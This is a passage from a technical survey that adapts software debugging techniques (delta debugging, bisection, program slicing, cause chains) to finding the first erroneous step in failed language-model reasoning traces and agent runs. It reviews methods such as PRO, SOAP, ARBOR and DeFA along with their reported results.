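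Hegde argues that most failed traces from LLaMA-2-7B-chat have no correct beginning worth keeping. Only about a third contain a false equation, and in about half of those the false equation is in the first step. By this count, at most 16% of failures have a correct beginning to keep. Telling the model what had gone wrong raised its success on a second attempt only from 15.1% to 18.5%. But the count is too pessimistic when the error is a misreading. The pens trace contains no false equation, so it would be counted as having nothing to keep, even though step 1 is correct and regenerating from step 2 would repair it.

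A stronger model could write the continuations instead. It would succeed more often from correct prefixes, so a drop in its success rate would be easier to see, but it would probably also recover from more mistakes, which would make the drop smaller. The best choice may be a model that usually solves the problem but seldom corrects earlier steps.

The answer may also not depend on the written step at all. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests this by replacing the reasoning with dots or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It concludes that, at least on its tasks, models often settle on an answer before they reason. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. The probability typically jumped to a high level well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step,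 and then stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A mistake after that point would not cause a drop, so regeneration could not find it.

Before that point, the text can strongly affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and found that they influenced the responses. Regeneration tests this dependence for each step. If the distribution of answers is the same with and without a step, the step has no measurable influence on the outcome, and correcting it would not have fixed the answer. The step may still be wrong, so a reader who wants to check the argument needs another method to find it.

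Sometimes the influence is real but spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint in favor of a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the questions, gave the model longer and longer opening portions of each trace, and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. In such a trace, the success rate falls a little at many steps, so correcting one of them would probably not be enough to fix the answer.

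## Minimal difference: delta debugging and bisection

Testing every prefix of a long trace takes thousands of continuations. Programmers have a similar problem when a program crashes on a large file and they want to know which part caused the crash. Delta debugging automates a faster search by removing large pieces of the input, running the program again and using each outcome to decide what to remove next. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes how to use it to shrink an input that fails and to isolate the difference between an input that fails and one that passes.

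### Shrinking a failing input

The shrinking algorithm is called ddmin. It starts with a failing input and works as follows:

1. Divide the input into n parts of similar size, with n = 2 at first.
2. Test each part alone. If one part still causes the failure, keep only that part and return to n = 2.
3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test what is left. If the failure persists, discard the removed part and continue with n − 1 parts, but never fewer than two.
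4. If nothing has worked, double n and try again with smaller parts. Stop when every part is a single element and none can go.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces ddmin on an eight-line program. Line 8 prints "Line 10" instead of "Line 7", and the program doesn't compile without line 1.

| What ddmin tests | Lines kept | Does the bug still occur? |
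|---|---|---|
| Each half | 1 to 4; 5 to 8 | No |
| Each quarter | 1, 2; 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | No |
| Everything except lines 1 and 2 | 3 to 8 | No |
| Everything except lines 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 to 8 | Yes |
| The same without lines 5 and 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes |
| Each remaining line alone | 1; 2; 7; 8 | No |
| The remaining lines without line 1 | 2, 7, 8 | No |
| The remaining lines without line 2 | 1, 7, 8 | Yes |
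| The same without line 7 | 1, 8 | Yes |

The search takes 16 different tests and returns lines 1 and 8. This result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Removing two or more elements at once might still leave a smaller failing input. Ruling that out would mean testing every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added element.

A 1-minimal result can also contain correct elements. Line 1 has no bug, but the failure can't occur without it.

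Zeller proves in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* that ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests for an input of n elements. In the best case, where a single element causes the failure whatever else the input contains, it needs at most 2 log₂ n. For 200 elements, the two limits are 40,600 tests and about 15.

Real inputs fall between these limits. An 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and ddmin reduced it to one line in 57 tests. A C program that crashed a compiler took 731 tests to shrink from 755 characters to 77, because many of the shortened programs were not valid C.

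### Three assumptions about the tests

Tao and Xue list three assumptions behind delta debugging. Monotonicity means that adding elements to a set that causes the failure never removes the failure. Unambiguity means that no two separate sets each cause the failure. Consistency means that every test has a clear outcome.

ddmin still returns a 1-minimal result when monotonicity fails, because its last round tries every single removal. But the result may have nothing to do with the original failure. Zeller gives the example of a program that fails whenever an HTML tag has no closing tag. The input opens and closes A, then opens B and never closes it. ddmin may cut the input after the opening A, see that this piece fails, and return A as the culprit. In the original input the closing tag had repaired A, and B caused the failure. A reasoning trace that makes a mistake and later corrects it has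 the same structure.

A stricter test can prevent some of these errors. When Zeller counted a crash only if it happened at the same place in the program as the original crash, one minimized input was 6,749 characters long instead of 2,121, because the shorter input had been causing a different crash. For the pens problem, a similar rule would count only the answer $1 as the failure and treat any other wrong answer as unresolved.

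Monotonicity also saves tests when it holds. In the eight-line example, eight of the 16 tests use subsets of line sets that had already failed to reproduce the bug, so a search that assumed monotonicity could skip them. Tao and Xue's method estimates how reliable monotonicity is during the search by counting the earlier tests that agreed with it and those that violated it. The more consistently they agreed, the more often the method skips a test whose outcome monotonicity predicts. It took 59.2% less time than CHISEL, a tool that learns which tests to try first, and 22.0% less than ProbDD, which picks tests using estimated probabilities for the elements. Its final programs were also slightly smaller.

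### Isolating the difference between success and failure

Shrinking uses only the tests that fail. Isolation keeps a passing input and a failing input and moves them toward each other. If a mixture of the two passes, it replaces the passing input, and if it fails, it replaces the failing one. Every test that passes or fails narrows the gap, so the search needs only about log₂ n tests when none are unresolved.

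Shrinking the line of HTML that crashed Mozilla to the bare SELECT tag took 26 tests. Isolation took 7 tests to reach one character, the opening bracket that turns the word SELECT into a tag. On the C program, isolation needed 59 tests and shrinking needed 731. With isolation, though, the programmer has to understand the one difference in the context of everything the two inputs share.

*Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) applies isolation to the variables of a running program. Its example program sorts 9, 8 and 7 correctly, but given 11 and 14 it prints 0 and 11. Cleve and Zeller pause a passing run and a failing run at the same line, copy some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing one, and let the passing run continue. Repeating this with different subsets leaves one variable whose value at that line causes the failure.

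The variable responsible for the failure changes during the run. At first it is the number of arguments, and later it is a third list entry, which the program should never have read. A cause transition is the point where one variable stops being the cause and another becomes the cause. Cleve and Zeller find these points with a binary search over time. Here the transition leads to the buggy call, which starts the sort with a length that is one too high.

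On 129 small faulty programs, cause transitions pointed exactly at the bug in only 4.7% of cases. A programmer who started from them would find the bug after reading at most a tenth of the code in 26.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the best earlier method.

The pens trace has similar transitions. If the price in a passing run is changed to $3 just after step 2, the model will usually answer $1. Just after step 3, the answer depends on the total and no longer on the price. The cause therefore first appears in the price at step 2 and moves to the total at step 3. Since both runs start from the same problem, the earliest cause must be something the model wrote.

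This search needs matching points in the two runs. In Cleve and Zeller's largest example, a compiler crash, the faulty code ran only in the failing run. It could not be compared with the passing run, so the nearest transition was at a later line. Two traces that solve a problem by different methods may have hardly any matching points.

### Cause chains without experiments

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, also describe a failure as a sequence of causes, but they don't alter the program's state. Their tool, FORECAST, runs passing and failing tests and records details such as which conditions held and where the program used each value. At each function that both kinds of run reach, it selects the details that best separate them. Its score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the same four counts as the suspiciousness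 formulas:

MCC = (ef × np − ep × nf) / √[(ef + nf) × (ef + ep) × (np + ep) × (np + nf)]

FORECAST normally drops causes with an MCC below 0.6, keeps at most ten, and lists them in the order in which they occur. A suspiciousness ranking doesn't use that order, which is one reason it put the consequences of the $3 price above the misreading. In the ten pens samples, the misreading (step 2) has an MCC of 0.58, and its consequences (steps 3 to 5) have 0.80. Listing the steps in order of occurrence would put the misreading first, but the 0.6 limit would narrowly exclude it.

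Smytzek and colleagues added these chains to the issue descriptions that five coding agents received for 300 software issues. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they resolved 48.5% of the issues without the chains and 70.9% with them. On Qwen3.5, the chains raised the share from 31.2% to 56.1%. A chain from a different issue gave no benefit. Shuffling the causes, or giving only their locations, removed most of the gain, so the agents were using both the content and the order.

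The chains came from developer tests that the benchmark normally hides, so they may have given the agents some information about the expected fix. But RepairAgent, which already ran those tests, gained more than any other agent. FORECAST also joins the causes with the words "leads to" in the text it gives the agent, but it doesn't check whether one cause produces the next, which only an experiment like Cleve and Zeller's could establish.

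### Finding the harmful part of a prompt

Delta debugging applies most directly to the text that a language model receives. Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, used it at Amazon Web Services to find which parts of an input cause a bad output. They put a unique marker around each sentence or paragraph, told the model to cite the markers in its reasoning, and searched only the cited passages. To test a subset of these passages, they began the model's response with only that subset and let the model finish. Because the model's output varies, they repeated each test and counted a subset as causing the failure only if more than a set number of attempts failed.

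One of their systems checks contracts against customer data and kept reporting that identical account numbers differed. The input had 502 marked paragraphs. The model cited 21 of them, and delta debugging reduced these to three in 28 runs. One was an instruction to match 12-digit account numbers strictly, and the other two contained the same number with and without hyphens. The error disappeared after the developers changed the instruction.

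Most of that reduction came from the model's own citations. If a passage influences the model but the model doesn't cite it, the search will miss it. Zhu and colleagues tested this risk with questions about an invented family tree. When they removed the cited passages, ten of eleven models answered at most 5% of questions correctly. The eleventh answered 23.3% correctly because it could work out some answers through a longer chain of family relationships. With only the cited passages, every model answered every question correctly. Citations may be less complete when a model responds to tone or emphasis than when it looks up facts.

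In another test, they planted false facts in the family tree. The model cited 13 passages for its wrong answer, and the 1-minimal set had seven. Those seven included the planted facts, but a person would still have to pick them out.

When a failure appeared in only some runs, Zhu and colleagues scored each passage by the share of failing runs that cited it minus the share of passing runs that did. They treated the majority answer as correct, which would have misled them if most runs had made the same mistake. The scores led them to an instruction that didn't specify whether a contract or its later amendment takes priority. Before they corrected it, six of ten runs cited the same passages, and afterwards all ten did.

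*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) shrinks prompts that work. The prompt contains a 1,749-character example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. ddmin removes characters as long as the formulas for two test requests stay the same. If a shortened prompt succeeds once but fails when repeated, the test counts as unresolved. Across six open models and two temperature settings, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average (range 38.4% to 87.3%). The models depended more on the labels and logical structure than on the explanatory prose.

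The second check didn't remove all the unreliable prompts. In ten further runs, only four of the six models always reproduced the original output at temperature 0, the least random setting, and only three did at the higher temperature. A prompt that works 80% of the time passes both checks 64% of the time, and ddmin tries so many prompts that some are bound to pass by luck. A search over reasoning steps would have the same problem.

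*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) guards against misleading tests by checking the result under real conditions. It shortens the descriptions that a coding agent reads when choosing among sets of instructions. ddmin removes clauses as long as a simulated agent still makes the right choice. The real agent then tries the shortened description, and if it chooses wrongly, the method puts back the clauses that help most. The descriptions became 48% shorter on average. A search over a trace could similarly use a few continuations for each test and many more for the final candidate.

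### Why deleting steps is different

The passages in Zhu and colleagues' tests are quotations from the input, and most of them make sense alone, but reasoning steps often don't. Deleting "let n be the number of packs" from a solution, for example, leaves the next line, "n = 18", without a definite meaning. If deleting code leaves a program that doesn't make sense, the compiler rejects it, and ddmin can treat the test as unresolved. But a language model will continue from almost any text, so it still produces an answer from a meaningless fragment, and the search counts that answer as a success or a failure.

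Deleting a mistake also leaves its consequences in place, as correcting step 2 of the pens trace did, so the misreading can look irrelevant to the failure.

In such a case, ddmin's result depends on the order of its tests. If it begins with steps 1 and 2, the model continues from the $3 price and usually fails, and the next round narrows the search to step 2. If it begins with steps 3 to 5, the model also fails, and the search ends at one of the consequences. Either half causes the failure on its own, which violates the assumption of unambiguity.

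Deleting only from the end of the trace avoids both difficulties. The remaining prefix contains everything its last step could refer to and none of the later consequences. The search is also much simpler, because a trace of 200 steps has only 200 places to cut.

### Bisection over prefixes

Bisection treats the problem alone as the passing case and the whole failed trace as the failing case. In a trace of 200 steps, it first measures the prefix success rate after step 100. If the rate is still high, the drop must come later, and the search continues after step 150. If the rate is already low, it continues after step 50. Eight probes are enough, because eight halvings can distinguish up to 256 steps. (A language model could instead say which half contains the error, but that would be a judgment about the text, with no new runs to support it.)

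*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) uses this search to label steps without human annotators. Its method, OmegaPRM, samples several continuations from the middle of a failed solution. If at least one reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM accepts the first half and searches the second. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It also stores the continuations in a tree so that later searches can reuse them. The method produced more than 1.5 million step labels for training a process reward model. EpicPRM (2025) labels steps with an adaptive form of the same binary search.

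Accepting a step because one continuation succeeds works badly when a model can recover from its mistakes. After the misreading in the pens trace, the assumed success rate was one in ten. The chance that at least one continuation succeeds is then 57% with eight continuations and 97% with 32. If one does, the search accepts the misreading and probably blames step 5, where the answer becomes final. Taking more samples therefore makes this rule less likely to find the mistake. Requiring a minimum success rate, such as half the rate from the problem alone, avoids this problem.

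### What a wrong probe costs

With 32 continuations for each probe, bisection over 200 steps needs 8 × 32 = 256 continuations. Testing every prefix needs 200 × 32 = 6,400, or 25 times as many.

With fewer probes, each one matters more, because bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. Sampling error sometimes puts a measured rate on the wrong side of the limit. If each probe has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all eight are right is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about 34% of searches end at the wrong step.

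Suppose the mistake is at step 130, but the first probe wrongly finds a low rate after step 100. The search moves to steps 1 to 100, where every later probe correctly finds a high rate, and ends at step 100. A single wrong probe always makes the search end right next to it, because all the correct probes that follow move the search back toward it. Measuring the rate again just before and just after the reported step will therefore usually reveal that the result is wrong. This takes two extra probes, or 64 continuations, but doesn't locate the actual mistake.

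Another remedy is to probe each point twice, and a third time if the first two results disagree. The majority result is then wrong 0.7% of the time, and the search returns the wrong step in about 6% of cases.

A Bayesian search uses the readings more efficiently. It gives each step a probability of being the one where the rate drops, starting at 1/200. After each probe, it multiplies a step's probability by 0.95 if the step is consistent with the reading and by 0.05 if not, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It places the next probe at the point that divides the total probability most evenly.

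In the example, the mistaken first reading leaves steps 101 to 200 with a combined probability of 5%. The next probe, after step 53, gives a high rate, and so do the probes that follow. Each of these readings moves probability toward the later steps, until the search returns to the half that bisection had permanently discarded.

| Search over 200 steps | Probes | Continuations | Chance of a wrong result |
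|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 8 | 256 | 34% |
| Bisection with two or three readings at each point | About 17 | About 540 | 6% |
| Bayesian search until one step reaches 95% | About 13 | About 420 | About 5% |

The Bayesian figures are rough estimates, and all three rows use an assumed 5% error rate for every probe. In practice the rate depends on the size of the drop. A Bayesian search can allow for this by using the actual count of successes, since 31 out of 32 is much stronger evidence of a sound prefix than 18 out of 32.

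### Mistakes that the trace corrects

Neither repeated probes nor Bayesian updating helps when the true success rate falls and rises again. Suppose a model misreads the problem at step 40 of a 200-step trace, corrects itself at step 90, and makes a second mistake at step 150 that it never corrects. The rate is low from step 40 to step 89, high again until step 149, and low from then on. The first probe, after step 100, finds a high rate, so bisection searches the second half and returns step 150. If the model had corrected itself at step 110 instead, the same probe would have found a low rate, and bisection would have returned step 40.

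Every reading in this example is accurate, so taking more would not change the result. Bisection still finds a real drop, because it always keeps a prefix with a high rate on one side and a prefix with a low rate on the other. When there are several drops, which one it finds depends on the position of the probes. Someone labelling steps would want step 40, while someone debugging the failure would usually want step 150.

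A coarse scan before the bisection would reveal both. Probing the problem alone and then every twentieth step up to 180 takes ten probes. In the first version of the example, the scan shows one drop between steps 20 and 40 and another between steps 140 and 160. Locating each drop takes up to five more probes, for a total of at most 20 probes and 640 continuations, a tenth of the number needed to test every prefix.

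Probing the problem alone also identifies capability gaps. In those cases, every later probe is likely to show a low success rate too, and plain bisection will identify step 1 as the first wrong step whatever it contains.

The scan will still miss a mistake that the model corrects within a few steps when both the mistake and the correction fall between two neighbouring probes. Closer spacing would catch more of these mistakes but require proportionally more probes. With a probe at every fifth step, the scan alone would take 40 probes, or 1,280 continuations.

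## Dependence: tracing a visible error back to its source

Prefix searches and delta debugging have to run the model again, which isn't possible for someone who has only a saved log. But the log may contain a value that is plainly wrong, such as an amount of change below zero. Programmers often work backwards from such a value to its source. According to *Locating Faults with Program Slicing*, Mark Weiser noticed this habit in the early 1980s and automated it as program slicing.

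### Program slicing

A slice is the set of statements in a program that could have affected one value at one place. A tool finds these statements by following two kinds of link backwards. A data dependence leads from a statement that uses a variable to the statement that last set it. A control dependence leads from a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs.

A static slice covers every possible run and is often very large, while a dynamic slice covers a single failing run. In the 13-line program that should return the middle of three numbers, the failing input is 2, 1, 3, and line 13 prints the wrong value of m. Line 2 sets m and line 7 overwrites it, so the first link back from line 13 leads to line 7, which contains the bug. The full dynamic slice also contains the three conditions that led to line 7 and the line that reads the input, so it excludes only one of the seven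 executed lines.

A dynamic slice can miss a fault that stops the right code from running. A relevant slice adds the conditions that could have changed the value if they had turned out differently. Following links back through a reasoning trace has the same weakness when the trace omits a case. In the example about numbers whose square is 9, the links from "the answer is 3" lead back to 3 × 3 = 9, which is correct, and never to the missing −3.

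On programs with a single fault, a programmer following the dynamic slice had to inspect 21% of the code on average, compared with 26% for the best suspiciousness formulas. But the formulas ranked a third of the faults first, and they did better on programs with several faults. The best strategy was to inspect at most the five most suspicious statements and then switch to the slice, which reduced the average to 15%. The same strategy would work on the ten pens samples, because the formulas ranked step 3 above the misreading in step 2, and step 3 depends directly on step 2.

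Slices can also go directly into the coverage matrix. *Combining Dynamic Slicing and Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2025) tests this on 22 small Java programs. Each output of each test gets its own column, which marks only the lines in that output's dynamic slice. In one example, a program calculates a car's braking distance and decides whether to warn the driver, but it uses the wrong friction value in rain. On one rainy test, the distance is wrong but the warning is still right. The new matrix records a failure for the distance and a pass for the warning, whereas an ordinary matrix records only one failing run.

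The experiments measured wasted effort, the number of correct statements a programmer inspects before reaching the fault. The figures here are for Ochiai.

| Experiment | Without slices | With slices |
|---|---|---|
| 7 programs, one output each | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 15 other programs, one output each | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| The first 7 programs, most with extra outputs | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The paper reports an improvement of about 5% to 15%. That matches the second experiment, but in the third, wasted effort fell by more than half. All the programs were small and had planted bugs, so these percentages may not hold for real software.

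In the first experiment, the results got worse because the slicing tool sometimes left out the faulty statement. The tool missed some dependences even though dependence in code has an exact definition. Slicing a reasoning trace requires recovering the dependences between steps from prose.

### Links between reasoning steps

In the pens trace, steps 1 and 2 depend only on the problem, step 3 uses both of their results, and steps 4 and 5 each use the result of the previous step. A slice from the wrong answer contains all five steps of this short trace because the answer depends on every one. In a trace of several hundred sentences, a slice could leave out abandoned attempts and checks that the answer doesn't use.

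The links also help separate new mistakes from inherited ones. Steps 3 to 5 inherit their wrong amounts, while step 2 depends only on the problem and contradicts it. A search backward from a wrong value can therefore stop at a wrong step whose sources are all correct.

Researchers have recovered these links between steps by asking a model to name each step's premises, reading a model's attention weights, and tracking what the reasoning has established so far.

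### Premises named by a model

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it, but would not be if any were removed. Its method, PARC, prompts a model to identify each step's premises, then checks the step's logic against those premises alone and its calculations in isolation.

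PARC calls a step an accumulation error if it passes these checks but has a wrong premise. Steps 3 to 5 of the pens trace are examples. PARC can catch the misreading in step 2 only if the problem counts as a premise.

Mukherjee and colleagues expected the shorter context to help because irrelevant text makes models worse at word problems. Models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked a step against only its premises than when they read everything before it.

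A missing premise does more damage than an unnecessary one, since it can make a sound step impossible to verify. On problems from the MATH collection, GPT-4o found 89.8% of the premises and Llama 3.1 70B found 96.8%. About 30% of the premises each model selected were unnecessary. Asking about every pair of steps separately raised the share of premises GPT-4o found from 93.7% to 99.0% on one set of solutions, but more of the premises it selected were wrong. This method also requires a number of questions that grows with the square of the trace's length.

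Even a small share of missing links matters when an error is far from its source. If a model finds each link with probability 0.9 and misses are independent, it recovers a complete path of five links 59% of the time and a path of ten links 35% of the time. With a probability of 0.97, the figures are 86% and 74%. If the trace had several paths to the source, the model would be more likely to recover at least one of them.

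### PRO: checking a step against the next one

PRO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to find where an error began when a checker notices it only later. It gives every step two checks. The incoming check asks whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps support the step. The outgoing check asks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. Let I(i) and O(i) be 1 if step i passes the incoming and outgoing checks, and 0 if it fails. Then define

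s = the smallest i with I(i) = 0,

e = the smallest i with I(i) = 0 or O(i) = 0,

with a value of infinity if there is no such step. The first rejected step, as defined earlier, is s, and PRO's pair of checks stops at e.

Wang and colleagues prove that e is never later than s and is sometimes earlier. Every step that could determine s could also determine e, so the minimum for e cannot be larger. e is earlier, for example, when every incoming check passes and one outgoing check fails, because s is then infinite while e is finite.

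The other theorem is that no rule based only on incoming checks can find e in every trace. Two traces can both pass every incoming check even if the first step fails its outgoing check in one (e = 1) and every outgoing check passes in the other (e is infinite). Such a rule must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

The theorems are correct but follow almost directly from the definitions. They show that outgoing checks can raise an alarm earlier, but not that the alarm is at the mistake. The outgoing check assumes that each step depends on the one before it. Step 1 of the pens trace gives the number of packs, which cannot support any statement about the price in step 2. A strict outgoing check would therefore fail step 1, even though that step is correct. A more lenient check would test only whether the two steps conflict.

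PRO guards against such false alarms. When a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, a model splits that step and the next into smaller units and checks them again. The search starts from the first failure that remains after this recheck. A model then reads the whole trace and proposes up to five possible sources of the error, and the starting point stays on the list.

The last stage tests each candidate step by having a model rewrite it from the same earlier steps and running the two checks on the new version. Another model call then chooses among the candidates, using the test results, the candidates' order and the position of the alarm.

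This test has the same problem described earlier for corrections that leave the later text in place. If the model corrects the price in step 2 to $2, step 3 still gives a total of $18, so the repaired step should fail its outgoing check. If the model instead rewrites step 3 using the $3 price, the total is again $18 and both checks can pass. Taken literally, the test would favour step 3, the consequence, over step 2, where the mistake was made. Wang and colleagues use the test only as supporting evidence, and the final choice can differ from its result.

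They tested PRO on 400 solutions to grade-school problems from *ProcessBench*. The table shows how often each method found the earliest error in the incorrect solutions. The comparison includes Graph of Verification, which groups steps into blocks, arranges the blocks in a dependence graph and checks them forwards.

| Model | One judgment of the whole trace | PARC | Graph of Verification | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
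| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 58.0% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 63.8% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model in the table, PRO found no more errors than a single judgment of the whole trace, but it accepted 95.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 79.3% for the single judgment. Wang and colleagues took the whole-trace figures from the benchmark's leaderboard, so some of the difference may come from different prompts. With three of the four models, PRO led Graph of Verification by at most two points, which is only a few solutions in a set this size.

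Number triangles, an arithmetic task in which later sums depend on earlier ones, give a clearer test of the idea. The size of the triangle controls how far a planted error can spread. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored 98.4% at size 2 and Graph of Verification scored 99.4%. At size 8, PRO scored 56.5% and Graph of Verification scored 46.6%. PRO's advantage grew at each size in between, as one would expect if it helps when an error appears far from its source.

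PRO also found more planted errors in medical reasoning than Graph of Verification with all four models, by 8 to 15 percentage points. But it accepted fewer correct traces. With Qwen2.5-32B, it accepted 71.1% of them, compared with 81.8% for Graph of Verification.

In one medical trace, the planted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Graph of Verification flagged step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic). PRO flagged step 2, the labeled error. But it is hard to see how the claim in step 2 could lead to the error in step 5, so the trace may contain two separate errors.

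Removing parts of PRO shows that its extra alarms are not useful on their own. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO without its three additions found 56.3% of the errors. Adding the outgoing checks and the finer division lowered this to 44.9%, and then adding the final choice among candidates raised it to 68.1%.

### SOAP: passing suspicion backwards through attention

A language model's attention weights determine how strongly each token draws on earlier tokens. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) use these weights as approximate links between an agent's steps. Their method, SOAP, looks for the decisive error in a failed run without generating any text.

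SOAP begins with a separate collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the wrong step. An open model reads each run, and SOAP averages its internal activations over each step to get one vector per step. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which these vectors vary. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so a step that projects weakly onto a selected group of directions is unusual. If q(t) is the average squared projection of step t, its base score is

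S(t) = 1 / [q(t) + ε],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The highest base score often belongs to a late symptom, such as an error message or a failed retry. SOAP therefore passes part of each score back to the steps that received attention. Let w(i, t) be the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i. The evidence passed back to step i is a weighted average over all later steps t:

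B(i) = Σ w(i, t) × S(t) / Σ w(i, t).

The final score is S(i) + γ × B(i), where γ is between 0 and 1. Here is how this could work on the pens trace, with γ = 0.6 and invented base scores and weights.

| Step | Base score | Attention from later steps | Evidence passed back | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 from step 2, 0.3 from step 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 from step 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
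| 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 from step 4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 from step 5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | None | 0 | 1.0 |

Step 3 has the highest base score, but its suspicion moves back to step 2, which narrowly overtakes it. The example also shows two weaknesses. SOAP divides each step's attention only among earlier steps, not the problem, so all of step 2's weight goes to step 1, even though step 2 uses nothing from it. Because B is an average, even a weak link from one suspicious step can also give an earlier step a large boost. SOAP can limit this by keeping only the strongest links from each step.

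Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on five sets of agent runs. With Qwen3.5-9B as the reading model, SOAP identified the labelled step more often than any other method using the same model.

| Set of runs | Best other method | Base score alone | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 39.7% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 21.8% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 59.9% | 61.4% | 61.8% |
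| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 23.3% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 20.3% | 21.0% | 23.2% |

Attention added 8.4 points on the generated Who&When runs, but at most 2.4 on the other sets. On CORRECT-Error, penalizing later steps did almost as well (61.6%). With a second reading model, tuning on the hand-built Who&When runs set γ to 0, which removed attention from the score. Most of SOAP's accuracy therefore comes from the base score, which doesn't measure dependence.

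The phrase "without step-level labels" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the runs that supply the directions. SOAP also uses labelled steps from another 20% of the runs to choose five settings: the model layer, the group of directions, the attention layers, the number of links and γ. For the hand-built Who&When runs, that 20% is about 12 runs.

Much of the method's accuracy comes from this tuning. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones and retuned the other settings on the labelled runs, accuracy on the generated Who&When runs was still 33.3%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The directions learned from failed runs add the remaining 14 points. Still, tuning on the few labels worked better than training a simple classifier on them, which reached 43.9% on the generated runs and 20.7% on the hand-built ones.

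### ARBOR: tracking what the reasoning has established

A step's sources may include an assumption made many steps earlier. In one logic puzzle, a model assumed Case 1 at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. Step 90 looks reasonable to a reader who has forgotten the assumption. ARBOR, by Li and colleagues, finds this kind of error by keeping a record of everything the reasoning has established.

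A language model first labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking a result or closing a branch. It also writes the step's content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact. Its output matched reference labels at least 89% of the time on every task.

Ordinary code then builds a tree. Each node holds a result or an assumption, along with everything settled on that branch, and each new result goes under the node it depends on. Exact checkers for the puzzle determine whether a result follows from the settled facts, whether the branch can still lead to a solution, and whether a final answer is correct. ARBOR flags an unsupported deduction if, for example, the model derives something the branch does not permit.

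Four experts reviewed steps flagged by ARBOR and by simpler methods. They confirmed 78% of the deductions ARBOR flagged as unsupported, but only 9% of the steps flagged by a process reward model and 11% of those flagged for low token confidence. In the puzzle above, the process reward model missed step 90 and flagged step 112, where the reasoning model correctly withdrew Case 1.

The gap is large partly because the comparison favors ARBOR. The process reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, but the tasks were logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. Li and colleagues also made it flag as much text as ARBOR did, whether or not its scores were low enough to suggest an error. ARBOR also has an exact checker for each task, which the reward model does not.

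The tree can also show which errors are on the path to the answer. On all three tasks, most wrong answers had an impossible deduction on the path to them, while few correct answers did. The earliest such deduction would be a natural candidate for the first wrong step, although Li and colleagues did not test how often it is in fact the first.

ARBOR works only where a program can represent the state of the reasoning and decide what is still possible, so Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs, open-ended reasoning and agents' work. They developed and tested the parser only on traces from the Qwen3 family. For the pens problem, someone would have to write a formal version with the correct price before ARBOR could reject step 2.

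### FALAT and DeFA: links between an agent's actions

Agents' work often has no exact checker, so two further methods use a language model to describe how steps are connected. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) have the model label the relation between pairs of suspicious steps. The later step may build on the earlier one, be unrelated to it, introduce a new error or correct an old one. FALAT discards errors that the agents corrected or never used, then assesses whether repairing one of the remaining steps would recover the right answer. Removing the labels lowered its accuracy on the generated Who&When runs from 42.0% to 37.3%.

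*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph of which steps use earlier instructions and results, and another of how suspected errors spread. In one run, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent leaves out a film when comparing the rankings at step 16, and the count given at step 19 is one too low. The links from step 19 lead back through step 16 to the table, which is correct, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

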